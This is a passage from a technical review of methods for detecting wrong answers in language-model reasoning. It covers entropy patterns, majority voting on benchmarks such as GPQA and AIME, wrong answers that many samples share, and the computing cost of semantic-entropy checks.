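The size of the effect is uncertain. In the first test, 63% of solutions were correct, but the results on the full GSM8K set imply an accuracy of about 90%. A random sample of 300 problems would almost never be that far off, so the two runs must have differed in some other way. When Zhao repeated the experiment with three random seeds, the gap between the two groups ranged from 5 to 14 percentage points, well below the original 22.

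A steady fall in entropy also doesn't rule out a consistent error. In the cone example, the completions might disagree after step 2, before the model has chosen a formula. After step 3 they would all give the same wrong answer, so the entropy would fall to zero and stay there. A solution whose completions agree on the wrong answer from the start would also pass, because its entropy never rises. Of the 221 solutions that passed in the first test, 69 were wrong. On average, entropy fell further in wrong solutions than in correct ones (0.68 nats compared with 0.59). Zhao attributes this partly to solutions that settle quickly on a wrong answer.

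On problems with short numerical answers, comparing the final answers of a few complete solutions worked slightly better than using the entropy pattern. Zhao accepted the 73.7% of problems on which the final answers agreed most. Of the accepted answers, 70.6% were correct with three solutions per problem and 69.7% with five. Using the entropy pattern to accept the same share of problems gave 68.8%.

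### Finding where the reasoning goes wrong

In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the point where a solution first goes wrong. They ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on problems from two US maths competitions, AMC and AIME. They had Gemini 3 Pro judge whether each paragraph of a solution was valid given the ones before it, and people checked those judgments.

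More than 85% of the changes from valid to invalid reasoning came in the first 30% of the solution. After an early error, the model typically continued with steps that made sense on their own but followed from a false premise. In 43.5% of the wrong solutions, only one paragraph was invalid, so mistakes like the one in the cone example seem common, at least for this model.

The researchers also measured token entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Unlike semantic entropy, it doesn't require several samples. On average, it rose sharply at the paragraph where an error began. This is encouraging, because the wrong formula in step 3 might show up as a rise in entropy even if the model is confident in every later step. But the researchers aligned the solutions at errors they had already located. A detector would have to find the errors without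 that help, and some sharp rises will also occur in valid reasoning, for instance when a model chooses between two good methods.

Zhu and colleagues then returned to the last valid paragraph before an error and sampled new continuations. In more than 20% of the failed solutions, at least one continuation reached the correct answer. In those cases, resampling from that paragraph could reveal a disagreement that resampling later steps would miss. In the others, the model may have lacked the knowledge or skill to solve the problem, or the researchers may have drawn too few samples to find a correct continuation.

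Gwak, Son and Kim (2025) also found that the pattern of entropy matters. In *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning*, they measured the average token entropy of each step in three reasoning models. In correct solutions to AIME problems, entropy tended to vary at first and then decline smoothly towards zero. In wrong solutions, it stayed roughly level, with occasional sharp jumps.

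They used the number of sudden changes in entropy to choose among five solutions to each problem. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the 2025 AIME, the average accuracy of a solution was 40%. Choosing the solution with the fewest sudden changes raised this to 53%, compared with 48% for choosing the one with the lowest average entropy. The exam has only 30 problems, so the gain over the average is about four problems. For Qwen3-8B, accuracy rose only from 67% to 69%. Outside maths, the method raised the 7B model's accuracy from 55% to 62% on the analytical reasoning part of the US law school admission test, but did not raise it on the logical reasoning part. Choosing the best of five solutions is also easier than deciding whether any of them is good enough to trust.

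The final answer may still give a clearer signal of error than the reasoning. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the two in a side experiment in *Know What You Know*, a paper about training. They sampled eight responses to each of 1,000 problems from two DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models and used entropy to predict which responses were wrong.

| Model | Entropy of the reasoning | Entropy of the answer |
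|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 0.745 | 0.778 |
| 7 billion parameters | 0.700 | 0.738 |

The figures are AUROCs. Scores based on the answer did better than scores based on the reasoning for both models, and the researchers found that response length did not explain the result. The difference is small, however, even though averaging over a long chain can obscure the few tokens that matter most. Most of the paper uses "entropy" to mean how improbable the model's tokens were on average, according to the probabilities the model assigned them, so these scores probably do not measure agreement between samples.

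Probes can also examine individual steps. *Where Does Reasoning Break?* (2026) argues that a detector should identify the first wrong step, and notes that semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT give only one score for the whole chain. In *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), probes trained to judge each step from the model's internal activations outperformed a simpler probe, which averaged the activations, by about 3% to 6% on three models. Such a probe could in principle flag the cone formula even if the model used it in all ten solutions, but training it requires someone to label many individual steps as right or wrong.

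## When different chains agree on the same wrong answer

Different chains of reasoning can lead to the same wrong answer, as eight of the ten solutions to the cone problem did. Comparing final answers helps only if wrong answers tend to differ. Much of the evidence on whether they do comes from studies of majority voting, most of them 2026 preprints that tested small or openly available models.

### The arithmetic of voting

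Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time. The accuracy of a vote over many solutions then depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. If the model gives the same wrong answer 50% of the time, that answer usually wins. If the wrong answers are instead spread evenly over ten values, each appears only 7% of the time, and the right answer usually wins.

| Solutions in the vote | Accuracy with one wrong answer at 0.5 | Accuracy with ten wrong answers at 0.07 |
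|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 24% | 63% |
| 40 | 7% | 97% |
| 100 | 1% | over 99.9% |

The right answer therefore doesn't need a majority, only a lead over every other answer. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives a lower limit on how reliably a vote finds the leading answer:

$$P(\text{the leading answer wins})\ \ge\ 1-(m-1)\,e^{-K\gamma^2/2}$$

K is the number of independent samples, m is the number of possible answers, and γ is the difference in probability between the leading answer and the next. Halving γ quadruples the number of samples needed for the same guarantee. The formula is conservative. In the example with ten wrong answers, it requires about 200 samples for a 95% guarantee, but 40 are enough in practice.

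When a question has only two possible answers, majority voting follows Condorcet's jury theorem, which *Odds Law* (2026) applies to language models. A large jury almost always reaches the right verdict if each independent juror is right more than half the time, and almost always the wrong one if each is right less than half the time. As the number of samples grows, voting accuracy on a benchmark approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right, a limit that *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) calls the modal ceiling.

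A consistency check can flag a wrong answer that a vote returns. The vote fails whenever a wrong answer is the most common, but the check misses the error only when nearly all the samples give that answer. If the wrong answer has a probability of 0.5, for example, the vote returns it, but only about half the samples agree. Their semantic entropy is at least as high as for the five-three-two split between Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne, so the check flags the answer.

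### Voting on hard science questions

Bahuguna measured how often voting lowers accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics with four options each. Two small models answered each question at least 64 times at a temperature of 0.7, writing out their reasoning first. Bahuguna used 47 questions to form the hypotheses and fixed those hypotheses before testing the other 151. The table gives the results for all 198.

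| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which voting lowered accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Average accuracy of one answer | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Average accuracy of a vote over 64 answers | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Largest loss on one question | 47 points | 46 points |
| Largest gain on one question | 66 points | 70 points |

Voting lowered accuracy on most questions but slightly raised the average, because the gains were larger than the losses. With four options, a right answer that loses the vote must have a probability below 50%, so voting can never lower accuracy on a question by more than 50 points. A right answer can win with a probability just above 25%, which raises accuracy by almost 75 points. Many losses are also small. If a model gets a question right 5% of the time, voting can lower its accuracy on that question by only 5 points.

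The headline figures are therefore less alarming than they seem. Across many questions, voting gives the model slightly more right answers, even on this hard benchmark. Llama's results are also weak evidence of anything specific to voting, since 27.3% is barely better than random guessing.

The losses would matter more if a program could tell in advance which questions to vote on. Using the reference answers to choose the best number of samples for each question would raise Qwen's accuracy to 48.6% and Llama's to 44.0%. These figures are too high, because the same samples determine both the choice and the score. Bahuguna estimates that the realistic gain over a single answer is 10 to 12 points for Qwen and 11 to 14 for Llama. None of the three signals in the study came close to that gain.

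### Why three signals failed to show when to vote

Qwen's most common answer was right more often when at least three quarters of the samples gave it, but even then it was right only about half the time. For Llama, high agreement made no clear difference to how often the most common answer was right.

| Share of samples giving the most common answer | Qwen: share of these answers that were right | Llama: share of these answers that were right |
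|---|---|---|
| 25% to 50% | 33.9% of 56 | 30.4% of 79 |
| 50% to 75% | 27.7% of 83 | 33.3% of 84 |
| 75% or more | 52.5% of 59 | 28.6% of 35 |

Llama's accuracy appears to fall at the highest level of agreement, but with only 35 questions the margin of error is about 15 points either way.

Bahuguna also tested a rule that draws eight samples, returns their most common answer if at least six agree, and otherwise votes over 64. Its accuracy was within 0.2 points of always voting over 64. Bahuguna does not explain why the rule didn't help, but its design may be part of the reason. When at least six of the eight samples agree, a vote over 64 will usually choose the same answer. When fewer than six agree, the rule votes anyway, even if a wrong answer has a narrow lead. It never falls back on a single sample, though doing so would help on questions where voting lowers accuracy.

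Another rule used token entropy, the model's uncertainty about each token, averaged over the whole chain of reasoning. This average measured how predictable the prose was, because Qwen's chains averaged 602 tokens and only one of those was the answer. In a subset of the samples, the average entropy was 0.2232 nats for the whole chain, 0.2237 for everything except the answer, and 0.0536 for the answer alone. Even if the model gave all four options equal probability, the answer token's entropy would be only 1.39 nats, which would raise the chain's average by about 0.002.

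To avoid this dilution, Bahuguna drew 12,672 new samples from Qwen and measured the answer-token margin, which is the difference in log-probability between the letter the model chose and the next-best letter. Samples that disagreed with the most common answer to their question still had a median margin of at least 20.4 nats, or odds of more than 700 million to one. Apparently the answer is settled during the reasoning, before the model writes the final token. A model can therefore assign almost all the probability to one answer at the end of each chain and still reach different answers in different chains.

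The margin contained some information about correctness. Across all questions, 82.0% of right answers had a margin above 10 nats, compared with 76.2% of wrong ones. But when Bahuguna compared right and wrong answers to the same question, the difference vanished. This can happen if easy questions produce both larger margins and more right answers. In that case, the margin helps identify easy questions, but not which of several conflicting answers to trust.

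Bahuguna revised several claims as a result. In the first version of the paper, which a workshop accepted, Bahuguna attributed the failure of both rules to confidence that does not track correctness. Bahuguna withdrew that explanation in the second version, attributing the entropy rule's failure to poor measurement and limiting the claim about confidence to comparisons within one question. In the third version, Bahuguna marked three further results about estimating accuracy from a few samples as unsupported because they depended on the random seed. The results on the answer-token margin come from one model, and no reviewer had seen them.

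The biggest gap is the lack of reasoning models. Bahuguna tried three through a paid online service, but one was unavailable and the other two often reached the output limit before giving an answer.

### Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike

Althoubi filled part of this gap with Qwen3, a family of open models that can answer with or without a long chain of thought. Both modes use the same weights, so a difference between the modes cannot come from training data or size. Althoubi tested the 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions in both modes, along with four other open models. Each model answered 1,171 problems eight times in each mode tested, giving 74,944 samples. The problems came from MATH-500, AIME, AMC, GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option questions on many subjects.

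To measure how alike the wrong answers were, Althoubi used a collision index, the chance that two wrong answers drawn from the same question match:

$$C=\sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

where n is the number of wrong answers to the question and $n_a$ is the number that give the particular answer a. Suppose a model solves a problem correctly twice in eight attempts. If four of the six wrong solutions give 12 and the other two give 15, the index is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) ÷ (6 × 5), or about 0.47. It would be 1 if all six matched and 0 if they all differed. The number of right answers has no direct effect on it.

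The index was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons, with a median increase of 0.133.

| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

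The multiple-choice scores are higher because there are only a few wrong options. Testing two models on five benchmarks doesn't amount to ten independent tests. Many of the individual differences could be due to chance, but their consistent direction is more convincing than any one of them.

Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so the two modes made errors on different sets of questions. The questions a model still gets wrong after long reasoning may have wrong answers that are more tempting. To control for this, Althoubi repeated the comparison on questions where both modes gave at least two wrong answers. The index was still higher with reasoning in all nine cases with enough questions, and the median increase was 0.124.

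Althoubi's control does not rule out mistakes in the reference answers, which can make a repeated right answer look like a consistent error. A question with such a mistake could pass the control because both modes would seem to get it wrong. Ding reports that some GPQA questions appear to have wrong or ambiguous reference answers. Such mistakes could explain some of the increase, though probably not all of it across five benchmarks.

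### Why voting suffers little

Voting should be less effective when wrong answers agree more often, but this matters only on questions the model often gets wrong. If more than half of the samples are right, the right answer wins even if all the wrong ones agree. Reasoning made these difficult questions less common. Averaged over the ten comparisons, the share of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6%. The reduction was smallest for the 8-billion-parameter model on GPQA Diamond, where the share fell from 47.0% to 33.9%.

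On MATH-500, voting over eight answers instead of using one raised accuracy by 1.1 points for the reasoning models and 3.5 points for the others. The reasoning models were already right about 95% of the time and had less room to improve, so their smaller gain is not strong evidence that reasoning weakens voting. Voting corrected about a quarter of each group's errors. On the other four benchmarks, it corrected a larger share of the reasoning models' errors (16%, compared with 9% for the others).

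On questions where most samples were wrong, the vote still found the right answer 9.8% of the time for the reasoning models and 14.4% for the other models. The difference fits the theory that matching errors hurt voting, but it was not statistically significant, and Althoubi presents it only as supporting evidence.

Weighting the votes by confidence did not help either. Althoubi tried 280 combinations of weighting method, model and benchmark, and weighting did not clearly beat an unweighted vote in any of them. Weighted and unweighted votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time.

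Agreement remained a good detector of errors, which matters more for consistency checks than the accuracy of the vote. The table gives its AUROC.

| | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, MATH-500 | 0.952 | 0.918 |
| 8B, other benchmarks | 0.869 | 0.805 |
| 32B, MATH-500 | 0.956 | 0.939 |
| 32B, other benchmarks | 0.893 | 0.830 |

Reasoning lowered the AUROC in all four rows, but a score above 0.9 on MATH-500 is well above the near-chance results on consistent errors. These tests include every kind of error, and many of the wrong answers evidently still differed across chains.

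Althoubi suggests that reasoning also explains why agreement failed in Bahuguna's study. That seems unlikely, because although both models Bahuguna tested wrote out short solutions, neither had a separate reasoning mode that could have made its errors more alike.

### What holds a wrong consensus together

Independent samples might agree on a wrong answer because, for each question, the model tends to give one wrong answer more often than others. Alternatively, something might link the samples drawn in one session, so that they agree more than independent samples would. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*.

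The researchers used data that Ding had collected from 53 people in a university course, who each drew 50 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 or its smaller versions. For each session that ended in a wrong majority, they used the other sessions on the same question to estimate how often the model gave each answer. They then simulated independent draws with those probabilities, kept the simulated votes that came out wrong, and compared the agreement in those votes with the agreement in the real session. They also drew their own samples from five open models, using the same prompt each time.

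| Models | Agreement reproduced on GPQA Diamond | Agreement reproduced on AIME |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 family, many people's prompts | 81–93% | 59–78% |
| Five open models, one prompt | 100–101% | 101–106% |

Some figures exceed 100% because the researchers had to estimate each model's preferences from a few sessions. For the open models, the tendency to give a particular wrong answer to each question accounts for all the agreement. This is roughly what one would expect, since separate requests with the same prompt and different seeds should be independent by design.

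The gap for GPT-4.1 may arise because each person in Ding's data wrote their own prompt, so the most common wrong answer could have changed between sessions. When the researchers let preferences vary between sessions, the simulation produced more agreement on AIME than was observed. They can't tell whether the prompts or the models caused the gap, because they never ran the open models with many prompts or GPT-4.1 with one. If the prompts caused it, sampling with several prompts would sometimes expose an error that recurs across samples from a single prompt.

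### Agreement on a letter

On a multiple-choice question, a model may favour an option partly because of its position. Ding tested this on 48 GPQA questions by drawing 50 answers with the options in their original order and 50 more in each of two shuffled orders. GPT-4.1 mini chose the same content in all three orders on 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 on 56%. Both chose option D about 15% of the time, although it was correct on a quarter of the questions.

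Shuffling also lowered the accuracy of the majority answer, from 50% to 29% for the mini version and from 46% to 39% for the full one. With so few questions, these drops may be partly due to chance. But the changes in content show that 50 samples can agree on a letter for reasons that have little to do with the science. A consistency check on multiple-choice questions should therefore shuffle the options between samples and compare the content of the answers.

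Reasoning also made Qwen3's wrong answers more alike on AIME, where answers are whole numbers and there are no options to choose from, so option position cannot fully explain the agreement.

### Evidence from stronger models

Few of these studies include leading reasoning models. Ding ran a small check on three of Anthropic's models, drawing ten answers to each of 48 GPQA questions. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most consistent, with at least 80% agreement on 88% of the questions, but 36% of those high-agreement answers were wrong. The error rate among high-agreement answers was 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 43% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

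Ding concludes that the most capable model was the most overconfident, as GPT-4.1 had been in its family. The evidence is thin, because Opus was right on 58% of the questions and Sonnet on 63%, a difference of about two questions. 58% is also low for a leading model in 2026, so the reference answers or the prompt, which asked for a direct answer, may have affected the result. Ding could not control the temperature or switch off the models' internal reasoning, and calls the check exploratory.

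*Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports a case in which models had to apply a set of rules whose exceptions had their own exceptions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both wrongly ruled a 59-year-old veteran ineligible in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 was right every time. A consistency check on either Claude model would have missed the error. However, three runs are very few, and Opus 4.6's accuracy on this set of rules rose from 89.7% in March to 98.5% in April under the same model name.

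Zhang, Gondara and Novikova's study of financial exams has more data. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both made consistent errors on 159 of the 4,264 items they had in common, 3.5 times as many as the researchers calculated would occur if the errors were unrelated. Some of this overlap is expected, because a hard question is hard for both models and can count as several items. The researchers report that 77.7% of consistent errors were identical in every version. This is hard to reconcile with their other figures, in which about 96% had the maximum consistency score, which by their definition means identical answers.

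These results show that leading models make consistent errors on reasoning questions, but not how often. However, most of GPT-5's errors on the law school admission test were inconsistent, since a majority vote corrected them.

### When to override the majority

Because a majority vote can be wrong, a system might look for evidence strong enough to override it. Ma and Zhang (2026) tested this in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, using 150 recent competition maths questions and three open reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B. Each vote used 16 solutions, and the majority answer was right 78.4% of the time on average.

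When the vote was wrong, the right answer appeared among the 16 solutions only 43% of the time. Even a perfect method of choosing among them would therefore have raised accuracy only to 87.7%.

Ma and Zhang then gathered eight new answers to each question and replaced the original vote if enough of them agreed on a different answer. When the new answers came from the same model's reasoning, they rarely changed the vote. Requiring five of the eight to agree changed only 1% of the votes and raised accuracy by 0.7 points, and requiring seven changed none.

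Although the new solutions were a poor way to replace wrong votes, they were a good way to identify them. Ma and Zhang report how often the new solutions agreed with the original vote, both overall and when the vote was wrong. From these figures one can calculate how often a confirmed vote was right:

| New solutions that had to match the vote | Votes confirmed | Wrong votes confirmed | Confirmed votes that were right |
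|---|---|---|---|
| At least 5 of 8 | 76.5% | 30.8% | 91% |
| At least 6 of 8 | 69.0% | 24.7% | 92% |
| At least 7 of 8 | 59.6% | 14.4% | 95% |
| All 8 | 48.0% | 8.2% | 96% |

This is some of the best evidence for consistency checks on reasoning models. Requiring all eight solutions to match would have caught about 92% of the wrong votes, although it would also have flagged many right ones. Competition maths is a favourable case, because the answers can take many values and unrelated mistakes rarely match. The wrong votes also came from only 57 questions.

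Programs were better than further reasoning at replacing wrong votes. Ma and Zhang asked the model to write eight programs that computed the answer, ran them, and compared the results. When at least six had to agree, the programs corrected 2.6 votes per 100 and made no correct votes wrong. Lowering the threshold to five raised corrections to 2.8 per 100 but made 0.7 correct votes wrong. The main obstacle was that many programs produced no usable answer.

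Running the code, rather than just writing it, appears to matter. In an earlier test with gpt-oss-20b, the researchers compared running a set of programs with asking the model to predict their output. Running them changed 15 votes and raised accuracy by 3.3 points, while using the predictions changed no votes. Those 15 votes came from only five questions, so the size of the gain is very uncertain.

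Ma and Zhang also took the eight new answers from a different model. A more accurate model corrected up to 9 votes per 100, but combining two models was never clearly better than using the stronger one alone. For example, the DeepSeek model's vote over 16 solutions was right 69.6% of the time. Letting eight solutions from Qwen3-30B override that vote raised accuracy to 83.6%, but voting over those eight alone gave 84.0%.

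## What the extra samples cost

Ma and Zhang's check caught most of the wrong votes, but it took 24 solutions per question, 16 for the vote and eight to confirm it. A chatbot normally writes one. Semantic entropy needs fewer samples, and researchers usually estimate that it takes five to ten times as much computation as an ordinary answer.

### Where the tenfold figure comes from

The tenfold figure is partly a count of answers. In the Nature paper, Farquhar and colleagues drew ten answers per question to calculate the entropy, plus the low-temperature answer they graded. That makes 11 answers, or ten if the system shows the user one of the samples. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) count the same way in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, describing a "5-to-10-fold" increase in cost because researchers typically draw five to ten samples.

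In their blog post, Farquhar and colleagues give a similar estimate of roughly ten times the computation of a plain answer. They consider about five samples "plenty", but their estimate also includes the work of comparing the answers. Axios' *Battling AI's error problem* gave a range of five to ten times a typical chatbot interaction. Farquhar told Axios that this would be a problem for some applications and "totally worth it" for others.

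The Oxford group argues in its blog post that the added reliability will often be worth the "extra pennies per query". But Kossen and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the Nature paper, call the cost "a major hurdle" to adoption. They had a reason to stress the expense, since they were introducing a cheaper method. The two views are compatible, because a few pennies per query matter little to a lawyer checking a citation but add up to a large expense for a company that answers a million questions a day.

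The blog post also compares the cost to that of using a chain of thought, which made sense when chains of thought were optional. Reasoning models now write one before they answer, so each extra sample in a consistency check adds the cost of another chain of thought.

### Reading, writing and comparing

A model has to process the prompt before it writes anything. All the samples share the same prompt, so a server can process it once and cache the result. Commercial services pass on much of the saving. For GPT-6 Sol, OpenAI charges $2 per million input tokens but only $0.20 per million for tokens already in the cache. Anthropic charges 2.5% to 10% of its usual input price for cached tokens, depending on the model.

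Caching matters most when the question comes with a long document. If a user asks about a 20,000-token contract, a 200-token answer from Sol costs 4.2 cents. Ten more answers would cost 42 cents if Sol processed the contract again each time, but only 6 cents with caching, plus at most 5 cents to store the contract.

This saving doesn't apply to the answers, because each sample needs its own output tokens. At $10 per million, Sol's output tokens also cost five times as much as its input tokens.

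The program makes more comparisons when the answers vary more, so doubtful questions take slightly more computation to check than easy ones. If all ten answers agree, the program compares each of the last nine with the first, checking entailment in both directions, which takes 18 calls to the entailment model. If no two agree, it compares all 45 pairs, which takes up to 90 calls, although it can skip the second direction whenever the first fails. Five answers of Canberra, three of Sydney and two of Melbourne would take up to 28 calls if the cities first appeared in that order.

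### What a check costs at 2026 prices

The table shows the cost of four cases with GPT-6 Sol. The first three use a 100-token question and the Nature procedure of one main answer and ten samples. Each comparison takes about 550 tokens of input and produces one word of output. In the chain-of-thought case, the program compares only the final answers, and the calculation assumes that OpenAI bills the reasoning as output.

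| | One answer | With the check | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200-token answer, compared by GPT-6 Luna | 0.22 cents | 2.5–2.9 cents | 11–13 |
| 200-token answer, compared by GPT-6 Sol | 0.22 cents | 4.4–12.3 cents | 20–56 |
| 10,000-token chain of thought and 200-token answer, compared by Luna | 10.2 cents | $1.13 | 11 |
| 120-token paragraph, checked claim by claim | 0.13 cents | about 6 cents | about 47 |

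Luna is much cheaper, at $0.10 per million input tokens. If Luna does the comparisons, the tenfold estimate is about right. With Sol, the comparisons can cost four times as much as all the answers, so the estimate holds only if a small model can judge entailment well enough. When the answers involve long chains of thought, the choice of comparison model hardly matters, because the reasoning accounts for nearly all of the cost.

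The paragraph case follows the claim-by-claim procedure that Farquhar and colleagues used for biographies, which had about seven claims each. Checking seven claims takes one request to list them, 14 to write questions (two batches of three questions per claim) and 126 to answer them (three answers per question), for a total of 141. The estimate of 6 cents assumes short requests, with about 150 tokens of input and five of output for each answer. It excludes the entailment calls, which a small model such as DeBERTa can handle.

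Using three questions per claim would cut this by nearly half. But Farquhar and colleagues found that the questions sometimes missed obvious aspects of a claim, and that writing good questions was the main source of errors in the procedure. They asked for a second batch to improve coverage.

List prices differ from a developer's own costs, so the ratios are a better guide than the dollar amounts. At list prices, the check would raise the bill for a million short answers a day from $2,200 to between $25,000 and $29,000. With 10,000-token chains, the bill would rise from about $100,000 to $1.13 million.

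### Waiting time

A service can shorten the wait by drawing all the samples at once. If a model writes 100 tokens a second, a 10,200-token response takes 102 seconds, and eleven in a row would take almost 19 minutes. In parallel they would take about as long as the slowest one, but the service would still have to generate and pay for all 112,200 tokens. The samples also fill places in the server's batches that other users' requests could have taken.

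Even a parallel check causes some delay. Chatbots usually display an answer as the model writes it, but the program can't calculate the final score until the last sample is complete. The company must either hold the answer back or add a warning after the user has started reading. The comparisons also take time. Running them all at once would be faster than sorting the answers one by one, but it would take 90 calls even when every answer agreed.

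### Getting more from fewer samples

The simplest way to save money is to draw fewer answers, but a small sample can easily miss a disagreement. If a model gives a particular wrong answer 80% of the time, all the samples will repeat it in 11% of cases with ten samples, 33% with five and 64% with two. The discrete score is zero whenever all the answers match, although two matching answers are much weaker evidence of certainty than ten.

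At Spotify, Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, corrected for this with Bayesian statistics. Their method starts with a rough assumption about how a model divides its probability among possible meanings, then updates it with each sample. In the basic version, the expected probability of meaning j is

$$\frac{\alpha+c_j}{K\alpha+N}$$

where N is the number of samples, $c_j$ is the number with that meaning, K is the number of possible meanings and α is the weight of the starting assumption. With three possible meanings and α set to 1, two matching answers give expected probabilities of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. The method then averages the entropy over all the distributions that could have produced those answers, weighted by how plausible they are. The result is 0.78 nats after two matching answers and 0.47 after ten, so the estimate falls as evidence of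 agreement builds up.

The full method also uses the model's probability for each answer it has written. If "Canberra" alone has a probability of 0.95, its meaning has a probability of at least 0.95, since other wordings can only add to it. If there were only one other possible meaning, the entropy would be at most 0.20 nats. The method can therefore give a useful estimate from a single sample, for which the discrete score is always zero.

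Ciosek and colleagues tested three models with 3 to 24 billion parameters on four of the five datasets from the Nature paper. The table shows the AUROC averaged over the 12 combinations of model and dataset.

| Method | Two samples | Five samples |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete semantic entropy | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Bayesian estimate | 0.75 | 0.78 |

The Bayesian estimate is clearly better with two samples, but most of its advantage is gone by five, so the more complicated calculation alone adds little at that point.

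Varying the number of samples per question reduces the total further. The program draws answers until its estimate is precise enough, so questions with a clear result need fewer. The abstract of the journal version by Ciosek and colleagues reports that this approach needs 53% as many samples as the original method for the same AUROC, while another version of the paper gives 59%. The average therefore falls from ten answers to five or six. *Efficient Hallucination Detection* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar reduction of about 50% from the same kind of stopping rule when the sample budget is small.

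The Spotify method needs token probabilities, which some commercial services do not provide. It also needs example questions to estimate how many distinct meanings a question's answers typically have. The researchers used 200 questions per dataset and generated 100 answers to each, though the answers did not need labels. A program that decides after each answer whether to draw another can't draw them all in parallel, so it may save money but make the user wait longer.

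On the largest model, Mistral Small 24B, the Bayesian method needed at least three samples to beat the alternatives that don't use entropy. With two samples on Google search questions, for example, it scored 0.705 and P(True) scored 0.731.

### Predicting the entropy from one answer

Kossen and colleagues avoid resampling once their detector is in use. They train a probe to predict from a model's internal activations whether ten samples would have high or low semantic entropy. To build the training set, they record the activations while the model writes one answer, then draw ten more at temperature 1 and calculate their semantic entropy. After training, the probe needs only the activations from one answer. It can also make a prediction before the model writes its first token, so a system could decline a question without generating anything.

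Across several models and datasets, the probes distinguished high from low entropy with an AUROC of roughly 0.7 to 0.95. In one test, the researchers gave Llama 2 7B passages that contained the answers to trivia questions. Its accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions also fell, although its training data included no questions with such passages.

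Many questions in BioASQ, the life-sciences dataset, have yes-or-no answers, which limits how far the samples can differ. Kossen and colleagues think their probe for Llama 2 7B scored so well on BioASQ partly because it could recognize these questions.

The entropy probes detected wrong answers almost as well as semantic entropy did. On questions from familiar datasets, they performed about as well as probes trained directly on whether answers were right. On a dataset left out of training, the entropy probes had the higher AUROC, by 0.02 to 0.11 depending on the model and the length of its answers. They can also be trained on questions alone, without reference answers. But running them requires access to the model's internal activations, which people who use a model through a commercial service usually don't have.

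Methods that estimate semantic entropy with less computation still miss errors that a model repeats consistently. When a model gives the same false answer every time, even a perfect entropy probe would predict zero. The adaptive method would stop sampling soonest on such questions, because the samples agree and the model assigns the answer a high probability. Tan and colleagues' probes did detect many consistent errors, but they were trained on answers labelled right or wrong. Training on entropy doesn't require those labels, but it leaves out the information that could reveal a consistent error.

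### Checking only some questions

A system could also run the full check only on selected questions. If it drew ten extra answers for one question in ten, it would generate twice as many answers overall, instead of eleven times as many. It could select questions by subject, for instance checking every answer about drug doses and none about film recommendations. Kossen and colleagues expect that the extra computation may confine semantic entropy to "only the most critical scenarios".

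Selecting by the model's own confidence is harder. The token probabilities of the first answer require the least extra computation, and they detected inconsistent errors moderately well in Tan and colleagues' tests. But Mudgal (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found almost no such signal in models with 360 million to 1 billion parameters. In 32 of 35 combinations of models and datasets, the average token entropy was close to zero whether the answers were right or wrong. On one question where the right answer was B, a model chose D with a token entropy of 0.000 bits, but five samples gave D, A, B, D and C.

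This result is puzzling, because a model that gives D a probability of over 99.9% should choose it nearly every time. The five samples may have been longer responses in which the model reasoned before answering and reached different letters. Mudgal's check used about 640 tokens per question, the total for five responses at the study's 128-token limit, while a single response used 2 to 120. If the samples were longer responses, the test changed how the model answered as well as how uncertainty was measured.

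Mudgal sampled every question five times from a small model and sent those whose answers had high entropy to a larger one. This reduces calls to the larger model, but the small model still has to answer every question five times. The method used more tokens than a single answer in all 35 combinations. Accuracy rose by as much as 50 percentage points, though some of the tests had only 20 questions, so a rise that large would be ten more correct answers. With Gemma 3 1B as the small model, accuracy fell by an average of 3 points. Gemma usually gave the same answer each time, even when it was wrong, so the check flagged almost nothing.

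### Is cost still the obstacle?

Token prices have fallen between some recent models, but not consistently. OpenAI's ChatGPT rates list output at $20 per million tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol and $10 for GPT-6 Sol, but $14 for the older GPT-5.3. Longer answers can outweigh lower prices. Adding a 10,000-token chain of thought to a 200-token answer multiplies the output by 51, so the price per token would have to fall by about 98% to offset it.

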